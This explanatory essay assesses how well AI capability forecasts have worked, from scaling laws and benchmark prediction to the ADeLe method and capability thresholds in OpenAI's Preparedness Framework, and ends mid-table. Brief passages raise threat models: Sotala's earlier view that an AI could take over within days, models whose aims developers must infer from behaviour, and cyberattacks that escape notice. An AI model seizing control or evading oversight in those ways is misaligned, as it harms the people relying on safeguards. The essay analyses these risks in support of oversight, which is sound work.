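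At least one of the few interactions that researchers have measured in AI models is large. On ARC-AGI-3, extra reasoning effort helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal when its memory between moves was poor, but hardly at all when its memory was good. Adding the separate gains from more effort and better memory would have predicted a score far above 100%. Some of that interaction exists only because a score can't exceed 100%. Still, a forecaster who used the effect of effort with poor memory to predict its effect with good memory would have been badly wrong.

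Theory might reduce the number of combinations worth testing. *Advanced agent properties*, an article on the AI safety website Arbital, tries to identify which cognitive thresholds would lead to which real-world abilities. One property it lists is choosing actions for their expected consequences. If a short list of such properties turned out to be correct, a developer could concentrate on systems about to gain one of them and ignore most other combinations. Checking the list would still require testing some of those other combinations, in case something important is missing from it.

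### Predicting an agent that plays better than you

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge held that authors cannot write convincing characters much more intelligent than themselves, because they would have to think of what those characters would do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* makes the same point about chess. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the moves you predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves.

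The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could always predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system more intelligent than any human. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no such person can exist. If Yampolskiy is right, a developer whose system becomes better than people at some kind of work will not be able to list in advance everything the system will do in that work.

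The proof shows only that a forecaster can't predict every decision a system makes. The forecaster may still be able to predict most of them. A beginner watching two grandmasters, for example, can often see that one is about to recapture a queen. The proof also covers only systems that are already more intelligent than the forecaster, so it doesn't apply when a company adds a camera to a warehouse robot far less capable than its engineers.

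A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that, because Deep Blue was a computer program, someone could predict its moves by working through the program on paper. This is possible in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who worked through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce a second of its play. They would also be running Deep Blue by hand, not foreseeing what it would do. Developers do something similar when they run a new system on a computer before releasing it. This is a good way to find out what the system does in the tests they have thought of, but they have to build the system first.

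A better reply is that a forecaster may be able to predict the outcome without knowing the moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not say where it would move, but they knew it would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article named after Vinge, describes this as being less sure of an intelligent program's exact actions but "more confident of the final outcome". It rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds more intelligent than their own. Nearly anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, an engineer could predict that the program would win more games if it searched deeper, without knowing how it would win them.

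This works for chess because the goal is explicit, the rules never change, and people have seen many games. A forecast about a new capacity may have none of these advantages. The programmers of a chess engine write down what counts as winning, but an AI model acquires its aims in training, and its developers have to infer them from its behaviour. Forecasters therefore also have to predict what the model is trying to achieve, which is quite difficult.

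A new capacity can also change which actions are possible. According to Arbital, a novice cannot imagine everything a powerful chess program might do, but knows it won't reach out and overturn the board. The novice can be sure of this only because the program has no arm. If engineers gave it one, the novice would have to consider the rest of the room too. It is therefore easier to predict that a system will get better at something it already does than to predict what else it will start doing.

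### An observer of early humans

Yudkowsky illustrated this problem with a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligent being and come across the ancestors of modern humans. The first observer thinks that brains and language might let these creatures design complex machines within thousands of years or even centuries. The second replies that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind, and that a hand axe is far less complex than a dividing cell. The second also doubts that the creatures could build anything complicated, since they cannot assemble proteins as cells do. The first observer cannot say how they would do it, only that they will think of something.

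Even the optimist is far too cautious. He ends by predicting that in a billion years, when brains have evolved further, they may be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as ten years. Extrapolating from the past would not have helped either observer much, since stone hand axes changed very little for more than a million years.

In a later dialogue by Yudkowsky, an intelligent machine argues that humans could never enrich uranium, because their muscles are too weak to spin a centrifuge fast enough and no human lives long enough to learn every skill involved. The machine was right about what one human body and brain could do, but it did not consider how people might compensate for these limits. They used electricity to spin the centrifuges and divided the work. A forecaster who assesses an AI model without the tools and other agents it could use might make the same mistake.

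One objection is that these stories rely on hindsight. Yudkowsky picked the one lineage that went on to build nuclear reactors. An observer who expected as much from octopuses because of their arms, elephants because of their trunks or whales because of their large brains would have been wrong. One reader remarked that if life began on many planets like Earth, very few might produce a technological civilisation. Another wrote that the first dialogue makes radical change look possible but not probable.

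Yudkowsky largely accepts this. He acknowledges that he chose the analogy using knowledge that it does not contain, and says its main purpose is to stop people from dismissing an outcome just because it sounds absurd. This defence is reasonable but makes the argument more modest. The observers should not have ruled out human civilisation, but the story does not show that they should have expected it. It also gives no reason to expect that the next capacity someone adds to an AI model will matter as much as language did.

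The observers might have done better by paying less attention to what a single human could do and more to whether each generation started with what the previous one had learned. If knowledge was accumulating, they would have had some reason to expect faster change, although not to expect uranium in particular. In reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson made the related point that useful changes to the brain could not pass from early humans to chimpanzees, but ideas spread easily from one human to another. How much language would change the world, and for whom, therefore depended partly on how easily its benefits spread.

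### What human experts reveal about more capable systems

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) takes another approach to more capable systems, asking what makes some people better than others at the same work. The research he reviews suggests that experts rarely work through all their options. They have learned which details matter, so they usually recognise a situation and know what to do. When a situation is unfamiliar, they imagine how it came about and what each action would lead to. A firefighter might picture attaching a rescue harness in several places and reject those that would injure the wearer.

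People can learn to make reliable judgments only in some fields. Sotala cites a list of professions in which experienced people perform well, including weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants, and another in which they perform badly, including stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and parole officers. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon finds out whether she was right, whereas an intelligence analyst gets a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy only if a field has stable regularities and the expert has had enough practice with quick, clear feedback.

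Better memory or faster learning should help most in fields with regular patterns and good feedback, and least where outcomes are close to random, so we can roughly forecast where a new capacity will be useful. A field can have regular patterns even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a game of skill because good decisions reliably improve a player's chances, even though she can lose any one hand.

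Sotala also suggests that a larger working memory might improve prediction. When people imagine how events will unfold, they can usually handle about three causes and six steps. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. He expected unemployment to rise from under 1% to perhaps 10%, but it rose more slowly, probably because the government was reluctant to close unproductive plants. Less skilled experts named only two factors and relied mostly on their political views. A system that could handle dozens of factors, and add the government's reluctance to its model after the first mistake, should do better than the professor.

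A system might not need to consider dozens of factors to make much better predictions. In a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, the best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away better than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. After the first year, their average error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. Many had no special knowledge of the subjects. Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than other people, so he infers that a modest increase in what a system can take into account might greatly improve its predictions.

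That inference is plausible but not very secure. Superforecasters earned the title by forecasting well, and they probably differed from other participants in motivation, practice and intelligence, as well as in how many factors they considered. Their advantage shows that people can do much better than average at such predictions, but not how much any one capacity adds.

Other limits are easier to calculate. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) describes a ball bouncing between round disks. Any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, it has grown about 240 million times, so an error the width of an atom has become as large as the disks. By this reasoning, a robot given eyesight a thousand times sharper could predict the ball's path for only about four more bounces, since 5^4 is 625. Anyone can work this out without building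 the robot, so the contribution of a better sense is predictable in at least some cases.

Even then, limits on prediction do not always limit what a system can do. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, notes that the statistics of a chaotic process may be predictable even when its exact course is not. Casinos make money this way without knowing where the roulette ball will land. A pinball player can also catch the ball on a flipper and aim it again, which removes most of the uncertainty. To predict what sharper eyesight would add to the robot's score, an engineer would need to consider how well the robot controls the flippers as well as how far ahead it can see.

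Sotala sees no reason why the limits of intelligence should lie close to the human level. Human brain size depends on factors such as the width of the birth canal and the energy the body can spare, which have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be. He also cites a long-running study of exceptionally able young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, about 7.5% of the most able quarter went on to earn patents, compared with 3.8% of the least able quarter. This suggests that greater ability still brings benefits at the top of the human range, but the result is a correlation and provides little evidence about intelligence beyond that range.

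Sotala's conclusions are about what is possible, not about how much a particular capacity will add. In the 2016 version of his paper, he considered it plausible that an AI could take over within days or weeks. In the abstract of the revised version, he leaves this out and claims only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, which he had also argued in the 2016 version.

A more capable system might also learn to make good predictions in fields that now seem unpredictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork, with no real experts, until scientists developed modern meteorology. To predict what the system could achieve in such a field, a forecaster would have to guess which theories and instruments it would invent.

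## How well forecasts of AI capabilities have done

If these arguments are right, many forecasts about AI should have failed. Their success has depended on what people were trying to predict. Suppose a company is about to train a language model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Researchers can forecast fairly well how accurately the new model will predict text. They have had mixed results forecasting what a model will score on a mathematics test or whether it will answer a particular customer's question correctly, and a poor record forecasting what new uses people will find for it.

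### Training error

During training, a language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its error is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that did come next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have an error of 0.69, and one that always gave it 100% would have an error of 0.

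Researchers forecast this error by fitting a scaling law to the results of existing models. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most common form for training error in 2022:

error = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the error that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the results of small models. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more parameters and more text. With the best choice, the error above E is proportional to the amount of computation raised to the power −ab/(a + b). If a and b were both 0.3, ten times the computation would cut that error by 29%, and a thousand times by 65%.

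Jared Kaplan and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that error falls predictably as scale increases over many orders of magnitude. But they concluded that developers should increase parameters much faster than data, while Hoffmann's team found that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as which parameters each team counted and how carefully it tuned its small models.

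Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) that tuning matters most. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. They fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise. It predicted the larger models accurately only when they tried 256. Small models are especially easy to misjudge because fewer combinations come close to the best result. At 4 million parameters 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

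Small experiments are worth this trouble because one training run with a billion parameters takes as much computing power as 1,024 runs with 34 million. But Lourie and colleagues found that forecasts became unreliable much more than one order of magnitude beyond the models in the fit, mainly because small models give little information about E. The table shows two invented laws, 1.0 + 2.0/c^0.10 and 1.5 + 1.5/c^0.14, where c is computing power relative to the smallest model.

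| Computing power | Error if E is 1.0 | Error if E is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.80 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.72 |

A researcher with slightly noisy results from the first three rows could not tell which law was right. Lourie and colleagues had this problem when they compared two ways of arranging the layers in a model. One design improved faster over the sizes they tested. Their laws implied that this design would stay ahead if both had the same E, but that the other would eventually overtake it if each had its own.

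### How steady learning can produce a sudden jump

Most users care more about a model's downstream performance, meaning its scores on tasks they want done, than about how well it predicts web pages. These scores may not rise smoothly as training error falls. Training error is an average over all kinds of text, so it can barely change even when the error on one kind changes a lot. If one token in a thousand is part of an arithmetic problem, and those tokens are about as hard to predict as others, halving the error on arithmetic would lower the average error by only 0.05%.

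Scoring can also turn a gradual change into a jump. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options. Across five increasingly large models, the probability of the correct option rises from 20% to 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%, while the most probable wrong option stays at 32%. If each model's answer is its most probable option, the first three models score 0 and the last two score 1. A benchmark's total score will jump if most of its questions switch from wrong to right at about the same model size, but rise gradually if they switch at different sizes.

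In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which language models scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved. Abilities that follow this pattern became known as emergent abilities. Other researchers found tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, and some on which scores fell and then recovered as models grew. If such cases are common, a developer cannot rely on tests of small models to predict what a large one will be able to do.

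Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden, just as a small gain in reliability per step can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. Some of the jumps disappeared when the scoring gave partial credit.

That reply was right about some tasks but not all, so a better choice of score did not solve the forecasting problem. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which certain improvements remained "stubbornly emergent". Other researchers linked sudden improvements to thresholds in training error. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Schaeffer's group, among others, for the view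 that benchmark scores are much harder to predict than training error.

The choice of score also depends on its purpose. A programmer may have no use for code that almost works, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters to them. Forecasters can use partial credit to see that an ability is developing, but they still have to work out when it will be good enough to use.

### Whether benchmark scores follow simple laws

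OpenAI had an early success in 2023, when it forecast GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. But larger models sometimes did worse on individual problems, even while the average improved.

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues to see how common such successes are. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, scores improved along a regular curve as training error fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, went up and down, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to follow.

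Choices that seemed minor also changed the results. Researchers compare models trained on different text by measuring their error on the same sample. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama seemed the better training text when the sample came from C4, but C4 seemed better when the sample was program code. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another team's, which used a different number of answer choices, among other things.

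Lourie and colleagues got the 39% by classifying tasks by the shape of their curves, so it is not the success rate of forecasts. A task with an irregular curve might still be predictable with a different formula. Some irregular results may also reflect weak experiments. On one yes-or-no reading test, a team's models showed no trend only because their training errors were too similar.

Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Earlier methods usually predict training error or something similar from computing power, then predict the score from that, so mistakes in the two steps can add up. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the score directly:

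−log(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α is 0.2, multiplying the computing power by 6.7 raises a score from 1% to 4%, from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 93%. The formula can thus describe a score that rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. Scores on multiple-choice tests are first corrected for guessing. On a test with four options, for example, 62.5% correct answers count as 50%, because 62.5% is halfway between the 25% expected from guessing and 100%.

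The formula, fitted to models that used less computing power, predicted the scores of models that used up to 6.7 times as much. The forecasts were wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average. The error ranged from 0.5 points on science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. On a programming test with low scores, an error of 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

This is a good record, but Krajewski and colleagues left out of the fit any result less than five points above chance, because such results were noisy. When every small model still scores near chance on a new task, a forecaster has only such results to use, and emergent abilities appear on this kind of task. All the models in the test also had the same mixture of data and the same ratio of text to parameters, and a company may want to change these in its next model.

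Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such forecasts can reach. They used Pythia, a family of eight public models with up to 12 billion parameters, and predicted how often the model trained with the most compute would solve word problems from GSM8K. The forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of that compute. When success meant solving a problem at least once in 10,000 attempts, the fit needed models trained with about a thirtieth of it.

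Even the reliable forecasts for a single attempt had an error of about 10% in −log(pass rate). If the true rate was 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a formula that predicts success from the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution. Its constants stayed stable even when they were estimated from models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target model, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall.

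The papers' results conflict less than their titles do. Krajewski and colleagues show that a team can predict its next model's scores on familiar benchmarks fairly well if it keeps its methods the same and its current models already do better than chance. Lourie and colleagues show that someone who picks a task from a long list, or combines results from different teams, often won't find a regular curve to extend. Krajewski's forecasts also extrapolated much less far than the hundredfold increase at which Schaeffer's became unreliable.

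### When developers change their methods

Forecasts from scaling laws depend on developers training the next model in much the same way as the last. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when training methods change, using the scores of about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them openly available. For each amount of computing power, they estimated a score that 98% of models should stay below. They fitted these estimates to models from one period, usually three months, and checked them against models from the next.

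On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the limit was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is less demanding than it sounds because most models fall far below the limit. Across all six benchmarks, the fitted curves missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat limit that ignored computing power. Zhang and colleagues made these comparisons only at levels of computing power that earlier models had covered.

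Mathematics did not follow the pattern. On the hardest level of a competition benchmark, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On a test of professional knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Developers had meanwhile learned to train models to reason at length, which probably explains much of the rise in mathematics. When models are compared by computing power, the limit in mathematics moved mainly for those that used the most, so developers may also have trained small models on more text. A law based on the models of 2022 would have badly underestimated small models three years later. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would detect a major new way of training only when new models started to exceed the old limits.

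A forecaster could instead look for signs of ability that appear before a model can pass a test. For example, a model that always makes a mistake somewhere in a proof may still assign high probability to most of the right steps. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution, giving more weight to some tokens, such as rare ones or those the model is uncertain about.

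Patel and colleagues used these measurements to rank 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. They chose the combination of measurements that worked best on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 when they ranked models by error on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, they used early stages of a training run to predict scores after 18 times as much computing power. Their predictions had about half the error of other methods.

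The ranking experiment does not predict scores, and Patel and colleagues had used some of the ranked models to choose their measurements. Their method also requires a written solution to each task, which is easy to get for an exam question but not for a task nobody has thought of yet.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, 2026 | 4 to 268 million parameters | Predicting text | Accurate about one order of magnitude ahead after thorough tuning |
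| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Models from Gadre's study | 46 language tasks | Regular curve on 39% of tasks |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 17 billion parameters | 12 benchmarks | Average error of 2.0 points with up to 6.7 times the computing power |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 14 million to 12 billion parameters | School word problems | About 10% error in −log(pass rate), up to about 100 times the computing power |
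| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000 models from many developers | 6 benchmarks | Stable limits on 4 benchmarks, but not in mathematics |
| Patel and colleagues | 18 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | 6 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks | Rank correlation of 0.81 |

### Success on a single task

A model's average score is little help to a user with a particular problem. A model that solves 80% of the problems in a mathematics competition might solve the user's problem easily or fail it every time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict success on individual questions with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels").

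The researchers wrote 18 scales that rate what a question demands, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more (very high demand). Eleven scales cover general capacities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it answers half the questions correctly.

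Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) give an example in the version of the paper that *Nature* published under the same title. A model with 14 billion parameters had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands only 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5% of that benchmark correctly. Questions from the hard half of an Olympiad benchmark demand 4 or 5 on some of the scales, and the model answered 13.3% of them correctly. People had described both benchmarks as tests of mathematical reasoning, and the difference in their demands explains how one model could seem both good and bad at it.

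For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to forecast the model's chance of answering a question correctly. The program used the question's 18 ratings and a number for how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this program with a language model they had trained to make the same forecasts from the question's text, and with a program that used an average of the numbers representing the question's words. The table shows how often each method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.50.

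| Questions to predict | Rated demands | Trained language model | Average of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Predictions based on rated demands were no more accurate than the trained language model's on familiar tasks, but their accuracy fell less on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, they still put one pair in four in the wrong order. Averaged over many questions, the estimated chances of success were quite accurate, typically off by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A company could therefore be more confident in using ADeLe to estimate how many of a thousand customer questions a model will answer correctly than to identify which ones.

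Microsoft's web page on the method, *ADeLe*, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to come from the comparison of pairs on familiar tasks, where the method scored 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models. On new benchmarks it scored 0.83 and 0.82. For OpenAI's o1, which answered the most questions correctly of the 15 models, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difficulty of predicting the strongest models mainly to a shortage of very hard questions in their collection. If they are right, the method will need new questions whenever models improve.

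ADeLe could in principle predict what a new capacity will contribute. Zhou and colleagues argue that reducing the 14-billion-parameter model's quantitative reasoning from 4.5 to 3 would hardly affect its score on GSM8K, but that reducing it to 1 would affect it greatly. This is plausible given what the questions require, but they did not change the model to check. A developer would also have to know in advance how much an upgrade would raise each ability, and ADeLe can measure only the abilities of existing systems. The 18 scales cover written questions, so they cannot be used to predict what a camera or a robot arm would add.

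### What people thought AI would be able to do

Before scaling laws for language models, people predicted the future of AI mainly from what it could already do. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes several cases in which this approach failed.

In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how many jobs computers might take over. They assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Over the next decade, neural networks learned to do many tasks that no programmer knew how to write rules for. Frey and Osborne had also stressed that success should be easy to measure. This turned out to matter for a different reason, which is that a developer can train a model by reward only if a program or a person can tell good answers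 from bad ones.

A few years later, many economists thought of AI as a cheap source of predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. Erdil counts this as another failure, because the next systems could write and draw. The description was quite accurate about the mechanism, since language models predict the next token. But it gave people little reason to expect that a model that predicted text well enough could also write programs. Even someone who forecast training error perfectly could have missed what people would use the models for.

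Erdil also reproduces a table from a 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng on what AI could and couldn't do at the time. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among the best-known uses of AI by 2025. The table described the AI of 2016 and was not a forecast, but it shows that a list of current uses would have been little help in guessing the next ones.

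Language models also learned to use language without first mastering sensing and movement, which Rodney Brooks's argument had suggested machines would need to do. Similar claims about video, physical experience and continual learning remain open. These failed predictions are a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that a particular capacity is required, but they don't show that every such claim is wrong. Erdil chose his examples to make a point, and nobody has counted how many claims of this kind held up.

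Some forecasts are too recent to judge. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction of the calculation, language models could affect about 20% of work, measured by wages, and automating 23% of that would be worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Labour makes up about half the cost of this work, and AI would save 30% of the labour, so the work would become 15% cheaper. That is an 18% gain in productivity on 4.6% of work, or about 0.8% overall. Erdil objects that the calculation covers only somewhat better versions of 2024's language models, not systems that can do things those models couldn't do at all.

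He accepts that trends are useful for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but there may be no trend to extend for tasks it cannot do yet. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 only six months after all the leading models had scored below 1%. A straight line through those near-zero scores would have put that result many years away.

Erdil prefers to reason from the resources that the human brain needs. He estimates that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. AI developers can already match both figures, so on this view they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations. Erdil assumes that developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30, and that the computing needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between their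 current total and 10^45. If their total grows a thousandfold by 2030, they will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives them a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He lowers this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The calculation makes its assumptions easy to see, but the answer depends heavily on them. If developers needed at most 10^36 operations instead of 10^45, the same reasoning would give 30% to 50%. This method doesn't yet have a track record to compare with the failures of extrapolation. In its best-known example, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast in 1999 that human-level AI would arrive by 2029. His forecast also relied on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and its deadline has not passed.

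### How far ahead each kind of forecast has worked

Training error has been the most predictable of the four targets. With careful tuning, researchers have forecast it about one order of magnitude beyond the models they fitted, and the general pattern of improvement has held over many more orders of magnitude. This is enough to help a company decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

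Forecasts of benchmark scores have been accurate to within a few points for models trained with several times the computing power of the models used to make the forecasts. In the better cases, they have been useful up to about a hundred times that computing power. They have worked for tasks on which existing models already beat chance and when developers kept to the same methods. They have not worked for many other tasks, and in mathematics a change in training seems to have mattered more than the trend.

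ADeLe can predict success on single tasks much better than chance, even on benchmarks it has not seen. But a model must first answer thousands of questions, so ADeLe forecasts how an existing model will do on new tasks. Nobody has shown that it can do this for models that don't exist yet.

Forecasts of new uses have no comparable record. Researchers can't calculate their average error, because the most important uses were missing from the lists people made in advance. Erdil's examples suggest that such lists became badly incomplete within a few years, but he selected failures, so his examples don't show how often careful forecasters were right.

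Adding a capacity often removes the conditions that the better forecasts depend on. Lourie and colleagues (2026) note that models with the same training error tend to have the same capabilities, but only if they learned from the same data. A developer who adds images, sound or recordings from a robot changes the data, so training error is no longer a reliable guide to what the model can do. New tools and memory can change what a system does without changing its training error, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. In both cases, the developer can measure the effect on existing tests soon after building the system, but scaling laws fitted to earlier models are little help in predicting it.

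## Consequences for forecasting and controlling advanced AI

Developers keep adding memory, tools and senses to AI systems even though scaling laws are of little use in predicting the effects. Forecasters can still improve their predictions by considering which capacities limit the others. Companies and governments can also write rules that take effect when a system reaches a certain level of capability, so that they don't have to forecast accurately when it will. Such rules work only if someone notices in time that a system has reached that level.

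### Forecasting from the weakest capacity

To forecast when AI will be able to do a difficult job, it helps to list the skills the job needs and find the one where AI falls furthest short. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that each of the severely harmful cyber incidents OpenAI examined had required three skills: finding serious flaws in software, automating an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to cause widespread damage or escape notice. GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, fell short on consistency. Its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first model to pass OpenAI's tests of all three.

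Two of the three scores had barely changed. The new model matched the old one on professional-level hacking puzzles, which test whether a model can find a solution within 12 attempts, so a forecaster who followed only the puzzles would have seen no progress. On the consistency test, which measures success on a single attempt, the new model scored 90%, up from 87%.

The security company Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model was good at narrow, well-defined tasks but completed none of the scenarios in the CyScenarioBench test and remained weak at long-term planning and adapting to changes. Planning may have replaced consistency as the bottleneck, or it may have been a problem all along that OpenAI's tests were too easy to reveal. Either way, forecasters should now pay more attention to planning than to further gains on puzzles.

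When a job needs several capacities, the chance that an AI system can do it depends on whether those capacities improve together and whether something else can make up for a weak one. Suppose the job needs planning, memory and consistency, and each has a 50% chance of being good enough by the end of 2028. If the three develop independently, the chance that all of them are ready is 12.5%. If the same training improves all three, the chance could be as high as 50%. If they develop independently but there is also an even chance that a notebook in the harness can make up for poor memory, the chance that the system can do the job rises to about 19%.

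AI models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, so 12.5% is probably too low, but nobody knows by how much. It would be more honest to give a range of years, and the assumptions behind each end of it, than to name a single year.

Testing combinations can narrow the range. Trying every set of capacities would take far too long, but a developer can concentrate on the additions users are most likely to make. Five additions, such as web access, a code interpreter and long-term memory, allow 32 possible systems. It would take 17 tests to cover the model alone, with each addition, with each pair and with all five. If the results with all five are much better than the single and paired results suggest, the developer knows that some larger combination matters and can look for it.

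Ranges are also more useful for planning. If safeguards take a year to build, a developer needs to know the chance that a model will require them within a year. A 10% chance may be a good reason to start, even if the most likely date is much later. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to become highly capable at cyberattacks "in the near future". About three months later, it released a model that it treated as having reached that level. The forecast was good, but it would have seemed equally good if that model had taken a year to arrive, so it was little help in deciding how fast to work.

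### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards. Thresholds reduce the need for forecasts because a developer can decide in advance how to respond to a capability without predicting which model will have it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical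 systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

OpenAI requires safeguards before the release of a High model, and also during the development of a Critical one. It committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified those safeguards. Automated tests with preset pass marks indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. An internal group then weighs the scores and other evidence, such as outside experts' opinions, and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

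The table shows three of the decisions OpenAI made under its cybersecurity thresholds in 2026.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Could not rule out High | Released it with the safeguards for High |
| 7 August | Astra | Could not rule out Critical | Paused work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
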